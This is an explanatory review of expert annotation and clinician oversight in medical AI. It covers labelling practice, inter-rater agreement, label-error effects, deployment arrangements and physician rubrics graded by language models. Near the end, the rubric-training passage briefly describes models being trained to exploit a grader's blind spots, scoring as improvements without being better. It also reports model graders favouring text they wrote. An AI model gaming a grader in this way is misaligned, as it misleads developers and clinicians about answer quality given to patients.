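# Expert annotation and clinician oversight in medical AI: what studies report and what they omit

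## What does "human in the loop" mean for a medical AI tool?

Medical AI tools are programs that take in information about a patient, such as an X-ray, blood results or a doctor's notes, and return a result for clinical use, such as a likely diagnosis, a risk score or a draft report. Developers build most of them by machine learning, in which the program works out its own rules from many examples. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 AI devices by December 5, 2025. HealthDay (2026) reported on a study that found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of them. Developers and researchers often offer a different assurance, that a human expert is "in the loop".

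"Human in the loop" covers two jobs. Some experts label the data that developers use to train and test a tool. Others, usually clinicians treating patients, check the tool's output. A radiologist who outlined tumours on old scans five years ago and one who checks the tool's result for a patient today both count as humans in the loop, but only the second can act on that result. When a paper presents expert involvement as a safeguard, readers therefore need to know when the expert acted and what the expert had the power to change.

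### One invented tool, from start to finish

Suppose a company builds a tool that sorts chest X-rays from family-doctor clinics into "normal" and "abnormal". The tool is invented, but real projects have carried out every step in its development and use.

Somebody first has to choose the tool's task, and a task such as identifying "normal" X-rays is hard to define. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that a normal film for a healthy young person may differ from one for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease, and that studies have defined "normal" differently. If a company counts old scarring as normal, careful labelling later will only train the tool to ignore scars more reliably. Experts can help with these early decisions. For the 18,000 chest X-rays in a public collection from two Vietnamese hospitals, the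 hospitals' most senior radiologists proposed the list of 28 labels, choosing conditions that are common and that a reader can tell apart on an X-ray (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2022, *VinDr-CXR*).

The next step is annotation, which means attaching labels to data, such as "pneumonia present" to an X-ray. An annotator is anyone who does this, clinician or not. During training the program adjusts itself until its outputs match the labels, so it can learn the annotators' consistent mistakes as well as their skill. Seventeen radiologists annotated the Vietnamese films. Three of them labelled each of the 15,000 training images, without seeing one another's answers or any clinical information about the patient. Many developers avoid this expense. CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays, used a program that pulls keywords out of existing radiology reports. Radiologists wrote those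 reports for the doctors treating the patients, and the program chose the labels.

The company also needs films that the tool has never seen, with answers it can treat as correct when it measures accuracy. Those answers are the reference standard. Many papers call them "ground truth", a term that suggests more certainty than a panel of readers can supply. CLAIM, a checklist for studies of AI in medical imaging, dropped it for "reference standard" in its 2024 update, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, a 2026 review. For the 3,000 Vietnamese test films, three radiologists again labelled each image independently. Two more experienced colleagues then went through the labels, discussed the disagreements and fixed the final answer. Settling disagreements in this way is adjudication. (How often annotators agree before anyone adjudicates is a separate matter,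 with its own statistics.)

An adjudicated label is still an opinion about an image. If all five radiologists miss a faint nodule and the tool flags it, the tool's finding counts as an error. Some tasks allow a firmer answer, and *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) mentions extra laboratory tests and, where available, patients' later outcomes. Who counts as an expert also varies. The ten-person panel in *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* (2026) included senior radiographers, who take X-rays, but they labelled only bone and joint findings, while radiologists labelled the chest. Papers that reuse a dataset can omit such details. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (2026) reuses the Vietnamese collection and describes each image as independently annotated by three experts, but doesn't mention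 the two senior readers who set the test labels.

Once a tool is built, experts may rate its outputs in a study. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026) describes a test of Janus-Pro-CXR, a program that drafts chest X-ray reports, on 296 patients. With the program's help, reports scored higher for quality and reading time fell by 18.3%. Such scores measure how good the reports are on average, but a low score doesn't change a report unless the study also gives the rater some say in the patient's care.

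Clinical review, by contrast, is a clinician's check of one AI output about one patient, with the power to change or reject it. An override is a decision to use that power. The invented tool might be reviewed this way at a clinic like the Singapore public clinic that Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) studied in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*. Since January 2025 the clinic has run every chest X-ray through a commercial program, Lunit INSIGHT CXR. If the program marks an X-ray normal, the doctor who ordered it may act before a radiologist has reported it. If the program marks it abnormal, it moves up the radiologists' queue. Doctors can override in both directions, by asking a radiologist to read a "normal" X-ray early or by treating at once on an "abnormal" one. Radiologists still report every X-ray by the next day at the latest, so some patients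 get one human check before they leave and a second afterwards, when the clinic can still call them back.

A clinician can also look at an output and simply accept it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. It is the main reason Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, warn that human review does not by itself remove the risk.

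The last form of oversight is monitoring after launch. A tool that worked well at first can get worse even if nobody changes it, because hospitals replace scanners and their patients change. Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into practice since 2019. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, report that it has recently paid more attention to monitoring them, with little published experience to draw on. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring service on past chest X-rays at two UK hospital organisations. The service tracked the incoming images, the AI outputs and how often human readers accepted those outputs. At one site, acceptance rose over ten sessions from roughly 70% to a little over 80%, as estimated with a statistical model. With only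 four readers and no correct answers for comparison, the team could not tell whether the readers had learned to trust a good tool or had begun to check less.

Clinician oversight covers all the ways clinicians check, correct, monitor or stop a tool in use. It includes clinical review and monitoring but not annotation. Readers can tell which of these a project had only if the study reports it, so reporting guidelines list what a published study must disclose. CLAIM's checklist, for example, includes the annotators' qualifications and training. The EQUATOR Network's *What is a reporting guideline?* adds that guideline developers should use an explicit method.

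### Silent, in the loop, on the loop

A hospital that buys the hypothetical tool has to decide what happens between the tool's output and the patient. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, sort the possible arrangements and ask what a hospital can learn from each. Suppose, for example, that a film shows a small tumour and the tool marks the film "normal".

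In silent deployment, the tool runs on incoming films and the hospital logs its outputs, but nobody treating the patient sees them. A radiologist reports the film as usual. If the tool misses a tumour that the radiologist sees, a later comparison reveals the mistake, which has not harmed the patient. This set-up produces evidence about the tool's accuracy on the hospital's own patients, differences between patient groups, and the number of alerts staff would have to handle.

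Before seven hospital organisations in Greater Manchester switched on a chest X-ray tool that can detect 124 findings, staff had to decide which findings should send a film to the front of the reporting queue. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) compared the tool's hidden outputs on 13,802 films from family doctors with its outputs on 1,282 older films from patients with confirmed lung cancer. Using all 41 findings that looked clinically significant would have flagged 97.3% of the cancers and moved 38% of the family doctors' films up the queue. A group of radiologists, reporting radiographers and chest physicians cut the list to 32 findings, which flagged 95.9% of the cancers and moved 22% of the family doctors' films. The clinicians had, in effect, accepted 18 more missed cancers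 among the 1,282 in return for a much shorter urgent queue, a use of expert judgement that neither "annotation" nor "review" describes. The cancer films came only from patients whose original report had noted something abnormal, so the figures cannot show how well the tool detects cancers that radiologists missed.

Silent deployment also cannot show what doctors will do once they see the outputs. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes this point about workload and reporting time, which cannot change while the outputs stay hidden. Practice in silent trials is uneven, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) notes that no formal guidelines for them exist. The review behind that announcement, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, found relatively little discussion of how people interact with the tools, perhaps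 because clinicians are not yet using them at that stage.

Poursoltan and colleagues use "human in the loop" to mean that a clinician sees the tool's output before anything happens to the patient. If the tool reports "normal" for a patient who has a tumour, the clinician may spot the tumour and override the tool, or may agree and send the patient home. The hospital records acceptances, edits, overrides and time spent, but these records are easy to over-read. Poursoltan and colleagues note that few edits may mean an accurate tool or weak scrutiny, and a log of clicks will look much the same either way. They recommend adjudicating the cases where clinician and tool disagree, and with good reason do not assume that the clinician is right. In a study they cite, on AI extraction of quality measures from hospital records, human error accounted for nearly half of the discrepancies. Adjudicating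 disagreements would still miss the tumour if the clinician had agreed with the tool.

The record of behaviour also does not show whether patients do better. To find out, a hospital needs to compare care with and without the tool, ideally in a randomised trial. Even the tool's accuracy becomes hard to measure once staff act on its output. For example, if a program warns that certain patients will deteriorate, and they recover after staff act on the warnings, the warnings look like false alarms in the data.

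With a human on the loop, the system acts first. The invented tool issues its "normal" result, the patient goes home, and staff review selected cases afterwards. Staff will find the tumour only if the tool passes them the film, for example because its confidence was low, or if an audit happens to select it. If radiologists re-read a random one in twenty "normal" films, they have a 5% chance of picking this one. The evidence from this set-up concerns which cases the system handed over, what the reviewers found, and whether they found errors in time to correct them. Nash and colleagues suggest this kind of random re-reading to monitor automatic reporting of normal chest X-rays. UK radiation rules currently forbid such reporting because a human must sign off each report, although the company Oxipit already holds a European CE mark for a product that does it.

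Poursoltan and colleagues add an automated arrangement, in which a system does a task at scale and hands over the cases that meet fixed criteria. They think a human in the loop may remain the right choice for many uses, and they do not treat the arrangements as successive stages.

### One phrase for both jobs

Poursoltan and colleagues reserve "human in the loop" for staff who review outputs. Much of the literature uses the term more loosely. Hartsock and colleagues begin their section on "human-in-the-loop oversight" with a definition that covers only review, in which qualified professionals check outputs, and correct them where necessary, before the outputs influence care. The next paragraph includes radiologists who annotate datasets during development, and the section then returns to review, with radiologists who edit AI-drafted reports before the drafts enter the patient's record. Someone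 who read the phrase in a paper citing this review could not tell whether it meant reviewing outputs or annotating data.

Some papers use "human in the loop" mainly for labelling data, and others mainly for checking a tool's output. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* (2026) applies it to labelling, where its core mechanisms include consensus among annotators and measures of their agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence in 3D Aortic CTA Segmentation for Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Management* (2026), it mostly means a physician who verifies the software's measurements of a patient's aorta, corrects them and keeps responsibility for the decision. *Clinicopathological and molecular characteristics of second primary colorectal cancer in cancer survivors* (2026), a dataset paper on bowel cancer, includes both meanings in a single table entry, which states that human experts did the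 initial labelling and that future users should validate model outputs with clinical experts.

Using "human in the loop" broadly has some merit, because annotation and review sometimes overlap. The aortic review describes feeding physicians' corrections back into training, which makes the reviewer an annotator too, possibly without the reviewer giving it much thought. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) deliberately applies the term to any human input that affects how people develop, run or supervise a system, but also warns that similar labels can refer to very different practices.

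Evidence for one meaning of "human in the loop" can be mistaken for evidence for another. *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026), a narrative review without standardised data extraction or pooled results, concludes that human-in-the-loop AI does better than either full automation or clinicians alone. It describes this kind of AI as clinicians validating, refining or overriding recommendations, but its list of interaction models also includes active learning, a training method in which the program selects the most useful examples for people to label. The conclusion does not separate the benefit of checking outputs from the benefit of better labels, so a hospital could not use it to tell whether its own doctors' checks would make a tool safer.

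## How do experts label medical data, and how reliable are the labels?

Better labels are one of the two possible benefits of having a "human in the loop", and their value depends on how people made them. *GS-BrainText* (Alex, Grover and colleagues, 2026) describes one annotation project in useful detail. The team wanted to test software that searches written reports of brain scans for 24 conditions, such as old strokes and particular tumours. It gathered 8,511 reports from five Scottish health boards, and its annotators labelled 2,431 of them to create the test set.

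### From written rules to independent labels

Labelling starts with written instructions, called a schema. A neurologist and a radiologist had helped design this one for an earlier project. Annotators mark each finding in the text, the words that say where in the brain it is or how old it is, and any negation. They mark negation separately because many reports mention a disease only to rule it out. They then use these marks to tick the conditions that apply to the report as a whole.

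Instructions also have to say how annotators should label uncertain findings. Radiologists hedge, particularly about strokes in younger patients, where a report may say "this may possibly be an ischaemic infarct". One team might label that as a stroke, while another might label it "uncertain". Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the same difference among large public X-ray collections. CheXpert has a separate category for uncertain findings, while ChestX-ray14 often labels them as present or absent. A model trained on one collection and tested on the other can score lower solely because the two handle uncertainty differently.

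The Scottish project's five annotators were a medical student, a junior doctor, a clinical fellow, a laboratory scientist and a consultant neurologist. All five practised on 115 reports in several rounds before they began. "Expert annotation" can therefore include a good deal of work by people early in their careers. This is not necessarily a flaw, since a student who has learned the schema well may apply it more consistently than a professor who has only skimmed it.

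Annotators should work independently so that they don't influence each other's answers. Having two people label everything doubles the cost, and few projects do it. In one dataset, at least two annotators labelled every report from the two smallest health boards but only about 10% of reports from the other three, so most of the final labels reflect only one annotator's judgement.

The annotators corrected labels that a program called EdIE-R had already added to each report. This saved a lot of time, but Alex and colleagues acknowledge that it also made any finding the program had missed easier for a person to miss. The team later used the corrected labels to test EdIE-R, which scored between 86 and 98 out of 100 at the five health boards. Because the annotators had started from EdIE-R's own labels, some of that success may reflect incorporation bias, in which a tool's output influences the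 answers it is tested against.

### Measuring agreement

A team should measure disagreements before it settles them, because they usually can't be seen in the final dataset. Alex and colleagues treated one annotator's ticks as the answer key for another's and calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of ticks that were right with the share of right answers that were ticked. Pairs of annotators scored between about 84 and 96 out of 100. The comparison did not include the consultant neurologist, so these scores measure how well the four less experienced annotators matched one another.

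F1 makes no allowance for luck. Two readers who both call nearly every film normal will agree most of the time even if neither looks at the films. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that readers A and B each check the same 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia.

| | B says positive | B says negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
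| A says positive | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| A says negative | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two readers agree on 15 + 70 = 85 of the 100 films, so observed agreement is 0.85. If each had assigned the same number of positives at random, A to a quarter of the films and B to a fifth, they would both have labeled 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 of the films positive and 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 negative, so chance agreement is 0.65. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the readers achieved, which here is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.20 / 0.35, or about 0.57.

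Kappa depends heavily on how common the finding is. If the two readers still disagree on 15 films, but both label only 2 films positive and 83 negative, observed agreement stays at 0.85. Chance agreement rises to about 0.83, and kappa drops to 0.13. Readers of a paper need the raw counts, or at least both observed agreement and kappa, to tell whether a low kappa reflects frequent disagreement or a rare finding.

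The terms used to describe kappa values are conventions that vary between scales. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) use a scale for Cohen's kappa on which 0.57 is "weak" and "strong" starts at 0.80. They use a different scale for Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, so they call an average Cohen's kappa of 0.255 "minimal" but a Fleiss' kappa of 0.236, from the same set of predictions, "fair".

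Published kappa values for medical tasks are often low. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) cites kappas from 0.24 to 0.63 for different findings on chest X-rays. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite a value of 0.085, barely better than chance, for clinicians who looked for pneumonia in written X-ray reports. The researchers who measured that value concluded that medical training alone does not produce good agreement.

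Kappa also requires a fixed list of items, and in some tasks the annotators have to find the items first. For *CytoCrowd*, Si, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked four pathologists, each with more than ten years' experience, to draw boxes around notable cells in 446 microscope images and assign each cell one of 34 diagnostic categories. Only 11.37% of the cells were marked by all four pathologists, while 34.78% were marked by only one. A statistic calculated only on the cells that all four found would leave out most of the disagreement.

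### Settling on one answer

The cheapest reference standard is a single reader's opinion. Kulkarni and colleagues, who worked for a radiology AI company, in 2021 described this as the usual practice. All of that reader's mistakes and habits become part of the reference standard.

A majority vote among independent readers removes many one-off errors. It is weaker on difficult cases, where two readers who miss a subtle tumour outvote the one who spots it, but it can still work well for routine classification. In Si and colleagues' project, a senior pathologist reviewed all 14,579 boxes and reduced them to 6,402 final objects. The majority-vote category matched the senior pathologist's for 90.3% of the cells that both had located, and five more elaborate statistical methods did slightly worse. However, the senior pathologist had seen the four pathologists' labels, so the two sets of answers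 were not independent. The 90.3% figure also excludes cells that the vote and the senior pathologist had not located in the same place.

Discussion lets an outvoted reader point out a tumour that the others missed. In a chest X-ray study that Kulkarni and colleagues cite, radiologists reached consensus on 41.8% of cases after their first independent readings and on 96.8% after adjudication. The second figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, and it doesn't show how often readers were persuaded by a good argument and how often they agreed because the most senior person spoke first or because they were tired. Alex and colleagues held regular meetings about hard cases, but where two annotators' versions of a report still differed, the team chose between them according to the annotators' expertise and consistency.

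Biopsy, further scans and later follow-up provide evidence from outside the image. They are the best reference standard available for questions such as "does this patient have cancer?" However, doctors biopsy patients who already look suspicious, so a test set made only of biopsied patients contains few of the cancers that nobody suspected. Follow-up can reveal those cancers, but it takes a year or more. Biopsies also need interpretation, and pathologists can disagree. In one study that Sylolypavan and colleagues cite, pathologists' agreement on the diagnosis of a group of breast lesions was low (kappa 0.34). For some tasks, such as estimating a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, no such outside test exists.

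The best source of labels depends on what the tool is for. A program that drafts radiology reports should arguably match what careful radiologists would write, and a consensus panel can supply that. A cancer detector also needs to find cancers that the panel would miss, so panel labels alone are not enough.

The last step is to freeze the reference standard, which means fixing the labels and recording their version and rules before anyone compares them with the tool's outputs. If the team skips this step and re-examines only the films on which the tool and a yes-or-no label disagree, the tool's score can only go up, because each correction turns an apparent error into a success, while films on which the tool and the label are both wrong keep their wrong labels.

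### What label errors do to a score

Even a small error rate in the labels can badly distort a tool's apparent accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Many annotation teams would be pleased with labels that have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which would mark 90 of the 100 ill patients as positive and 855 of the 900 healthy patients as negative.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
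|---|---|---|---|
| Label positive | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Label negative | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A perfect model would flag all 100 ill patients and nobody else. It would flag only 90 of the 135 patients labeled positive, so its apparent sensitivity would be 90/135, or 67%. The other 45 are healthy people with wrong labels, who would be counted as missed cases. Apparent specificity would fall much less, to 855/865, or about 99%.

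In general, a perfect model's apparent sensitivity is

(prevalence × label sensitivity) / (prevalence × label sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − label specificity))

If half the patients are ill, a perfect model's measured sensitivity is 95% against labels with the same error rates. If 1% are ill, as in many screening programmes, it is 15%, because healthy patients wrongly labelled ill far outnumber ill patients correctly labelled ill.

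Labeling errors can also inflate a model's score. A second model that had learned to reproduce the annotators' labels exactly, mistakes included, would score 100% on both measures, although it would miss one ill patient in ten and raise 45 false alarms. A developer who chose between the two models by test score would pick the worse one. A model can learn the errors only if they follow a pattern, as they do when an annotator always labels a certain harmless shadow as pneumonia. Random errors lower the scores of both good and bad models.

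### A second look at public chest X-rays

Labels in some widely used collections are much worse than in that example. Rafferty and Rajan asked two board-certified radiologists to re-read 240 chest X-rays from two large American collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, whose labels came from the same keyword program. The sample contained 20 images from each collection for each of six labels: no finding, lung cancer, enlarged heart, fluid around the lung, pneumonia and collapsed lung. The radiologists saw each image's label, said whether they agreed and, if not, proposed another.

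The two reviewers agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels, and each agreed with about half of the CheXpert labels. Agreement was highest for "no finding", at 75% to 85%. For pneumonia in CheXpert, they agreed with 35% and 15% of the labels. Agreement was also low for lung cancer, at 15% to 40%, probably in part because the study counted the collections' broader label "lung lesion" as lung cancer.

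The written reports help show where the errors came from. At least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 of the CheXpert images, and the original report supported the radiologist in 64 of those cases. The keyword program often handled negation incorrectly. For example, one MIMIC-CXR report ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the patient's film is labeled "pneumonia".

These percentages do not estimate how many labels in the whole collections are wrong, because the sample gave rare findings the same weight as common ones. Five of its six groups consisted of positive labels, so it was better at exposing false positives than missed disease. The radiologists were also shown the label, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The two disagreed on about a fifth of the images, usually because one accepted the label and the other saw nothing abnormal or could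 not make out the finding. Some apparent label errors are therefore ordinary disagreements about hard images.

The study tests the shortcut of replacing annotators with software. A project can avoid the negation errors by paying people to look at the films. Even a better keyword program could not recover findings that the original reports omit. Kulkarni and colleagues note that radiologists usually write down what matters for the patient's current problem and leave out other things they can see.

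### Eleven consultants, eleven models

Even when experienced doctors label the data themselves, the resulting models can differ greatly. Sylolypavan and colleagues used labels from 11 consultants at a Glasgow intensive care unit, who had each graded the same 60 snapshots of patients' data from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). Each snapshot gave the doses of two drugs and four measurements, including heart rate and blood pressure. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades and ran all 11 on 2,600 snapshots from a different intensive-care dataset. Half came from the last hour before a patient left the unit alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there.

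The models often gave the same patient different grades. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from about zero to 0.48, with the average of 0.255 mentioned above. Agreement was lower for patients about to leave (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than for those about to die (0.267).

For example, one consultant gave the worst grade to 10% of the snapshots and the middle grade to 3.3%, while another gave the worst grade to 1.7% and the middle grade to 36.7%. The models trained on their grades differed in the same way, giving the worst grade 11.2% and 1.5% of the time on the new patients. Each model had reproduced its own consultant's grading comparatively well, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the difference. The two consultants seem to have used different thresholds, and a hospital using the first model would get several times as many alarms as one using the second.

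A majority vote of all 11 consultants, the usual way to settle disagreements, produced a poor model, with an F1 score of 0.254 out of 1. The researchers then took the vote only among consultants whose grades a model could learn easily, and the score rose to 0.438. They recommend checking this "learnability" before seeking consensus, but the study doesn't give enough support for that advice. A model can easily learn the grades of a consultant who follows a crude rule, even if the rule is bad. When the researchers tested the models on five hours of data per patient with looser cut-offs, the selective vote was only slightly better than the full one. The scoring also counted a grade as correct if it predicted death or discharge within the hour, although the consultants weren't asked to predict either.

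Most of the models, trained on 60 cases with few at the worst grade, performed badly, and the researchers call for a larger study. Their evidence better supports the narrower point that the choice of annotator changes what a model does. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* cites the work as proof that datasets need human correction, but the two consultants would have corrected the labels in different directions.

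### What a label leaves out

Some researchers think the labels have a more basic problem than disagreement between experts. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months in 2019 observing the radiology department of a large American hospital as it assessed five AI tools. They followed 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, and sat in on 31 evaluation meetings. All five tools came with impressive accuracy figures but disappointed in the hospital's own trials. One manager exclaimed, "The segmentation is atrocious!" on seeing how one tool had outlined a brain tumour.

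To find an explanation, the managers asked how the developers had obtained their labels. For the mammography tool, the readers had judged each image without seeing the patient's earlier ones, because the developers wanted to compare human and machine fairly, using the same information. The managers said that a radiologist who ignored earlier images in practice would be committing malpractice. The radiologists who annotated the Vietnamese films were similarly restricted, since they had no clinical information.

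Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish "know-what", the conclusion an expert can state, from "know-how", the practices the expert uses to reach it. Radiologists compare old images, weigh the patient's history, order another scan or call a colleague, which lets them reach a usable decision when the image alone is ambiguous. A label records only the decision. A model trained on labels therefore learns the experts' conclusions but not how they handle uncertainty, and measuring its accuracy against the same labels cannot detect this gap.

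The hospital's trials are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The mammography tool's developers had used biopsy results, while the hospital compared the tool mostly with one radiologist's opinion. A poor result could mean that the tool was bad, that the hospital's patients were different, or that the radiologist was wrong, which the managers themselves noticed in some cases. If biopsies confirm the cancers a tool finds and follow-up shows that it misses few, it hardly matters that the tool doesn't work the way radiologists do.

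The argument is strongest where no outside test exists. The bone-age tool's reference standard was the average of three paediatric radiologists' estimates, and the hospital's radiologists had trained with different atlases and methods. For this tool, "accurate" therefore means little more than close to those three radiologists' average. The hospital still went ahead with the bone-age, brain-tumour and chest X-ray tools. Managers thought the existing method of measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost anything would improve on it. The chest X-ray tool would only change the order in which radiologists read the films, and they would still read every one.

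Some researchers now try to record part of this know-how. *GazeXPErT* (Wu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 13 readers, six of them trainees, as they searched 346 whole-body cancer scans for tumours. It also logged how they scrolled and adjusted the image, and the readers marked each suspicious spot as "certain" or "uncertain". In a first experiment, adding the gaze data improved a model's tumour outlines from 0.60 to 0.68 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The readers knew only the patient's age, sex and type of cancer, so the recordings show how experts look at a scan, but not how they use a patient's earlier images or consult a colleague.

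### Physicians who grade chatbots

A single label cannot capture the quality of a chatbot's reply, which can be right about a child's fever but omit the warning signs and be far too long. Developers of language models therefore ask physicians to write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading replies to one particular question. Each criterion adds or subtracts points. A rubric might reward telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and penalise inventing a dose.

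The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria for judging replies. Physicians wrote the criteria, but GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's own models, grades the replies against them.

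To check the grader, OpenAI also had physicians apply 34 widely used criteria by hand. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the results in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The data contain 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one reply with one criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all judgments were "yes", chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. If we treat every case as having two raters, the formula above gives a kappa of roughly 0.36.

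Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of this disagreement. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the judgments and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case and chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. Personal habits mattered far more among the Glasgow consultants, perhaps because a five-point scale leaves more room for such habits than a yes-or-no question does.

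Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies but disagreed about middling ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Developers could reduce disagreement by adding the missing details, but only modestly, because these problems explained only about 3% of the variation.

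A successor, HealthBench Professional, followed in 2026. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as having 525 cases built around clinicians' questions, each with its own physician-developed rubric, and a score that includes an adjustment for reply length. Length can sway automated grading, and a long reply has more chances to meet a criterion. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 outscored physicians on the test, even when the physicians had unlimited time and web access. The comparison covers written work, such as text consultations, documentation and research questions.

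*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 2,500 cases, gives every case exactly 30 criteria and awards no credit to a reply that scores below a threshold set with physicians' help. It uses two model graders, one trained under physicians' supervision, whereas HealthBench uses a single grader.

### When a model replaces the physician rater

Researchers hand the grading to a model mainly to save physicians' time. Physicians can write a rubric once, but it has to be applied again to each new chatbot, and grading thousands of conversations would take a panel of doctors months. Models can do very well on narrow grading tasks. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used model graders for tasks such as extracting the diagnoses from a reply or finding one diagnosis in a list. An experienced clinician checked their work, and every grader reached an F1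 score of at least 0.97.

Judging quality is harder, and the usual defence of using models for it is that they agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that HealthBench's grader reached an F1 score of 0.709 against physicians' judgments, close to the physicians' agreement among themselves. In MedHELM, a benchmark of 121 medical tasks, agreement between a jury of several models and clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 among clinicians.

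Matching one clinician is a reasonable argument for using a model in place of a single physician, but a weaker one for using it in place of a panel. When individual clinicians agree at only 0.43, the average of five is much more reliable than any one of them. The HealthBench figure also covers only the 34 shared criteria, so it doesn't show how well the model applies the thousands that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

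Average agreement between model graders and clinicians can hide large differences between criteria. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five model graders with clinicians in which even the best grader matched the clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria, and combining the graders into a jury helped little. It recommends validating a grader separately on each criterion, because a model may judge a reply's completeness well but its safety poorly.

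A model grader also makes different kinds of errors from a group of physicians. Among 186 physicians, one person's severity partly cancels another's leniency, but a single model applies the same bias to every reply, so more grading will not average it out. One known bias is towards text that the model wrote itself or that is familiar to it, which matters when a company uses one of its models to grade the others. Repeating the test does little to guard against such errors. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a study in which two small models gave highly repeatable scores that barely tracked those of a human panel. A physician can also decline to judge a reply for lack of information. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports that it is still unclear whether a model grader will identify such cases.

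When a model does the rating, most of the human expertise goes into the rubric. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a non-medical test in which replacing model-written criteria with experts' criteria raised graders' accuracy by about 27%. Medicine has less evidence of this kind. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) notes that earlier clinical evaluations had not separated the rubric's effect from that of the replies being graded. The questions asked about who labeled an X-ray therefore also apply to who wrote a rubric. *EvidenceAgentBench*, for instance, takes its reference answers from systematic reviews, a firmer basis than one doctor's opinion, but its sole author drafted the rubrics and physicians have not finished checking them.

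Developers have also begun to use rubrics for training. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) cites work in which a model earned rewards for meeting rubric criteria and improved substantially on HealthBench. Such training should give patients better answers if the criteria are good and the grader applies them properly. But if the grader consistently misses certain errors, training will reward replies that exploit this, and a test that uses the same grader will score those replies as improvements.

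## What do studies report about their annotators?

Readers who want to judge a tool's labels usually have only the published paper to go on. Several research teams have reviewed large numbers of these papers and counted how many report the number of annotators, their qualifications, how often they agreed and how disagreements were handled. Papers report who did the labelling fairly often, but they give evidence of how well it was done much less often.

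### Teeth and cervical smears

In the newest count, *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) examined 44 dental studies of AI tools that look for inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. Seventeen gave a statistic for how well annotators had agreed on the study's own labels. Another 17 gave no information about agreement, 7 mentioned a consensus but no figure, and 3 gave a figure for something other than their own labels. The last three groups, 27 studies in all, offer no basis for judging the labels' quality. Reported agreement was as low as a kappa of 0.27. Seven studies left out the number of annotators, and the median among the rest was two.

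Alkhattab and Bokhary coded the studies in a single pass with help from a language model. They checked each study's type of reference standard against its methods section, but no second person repeated the coding, so their review has no agreement figure either.

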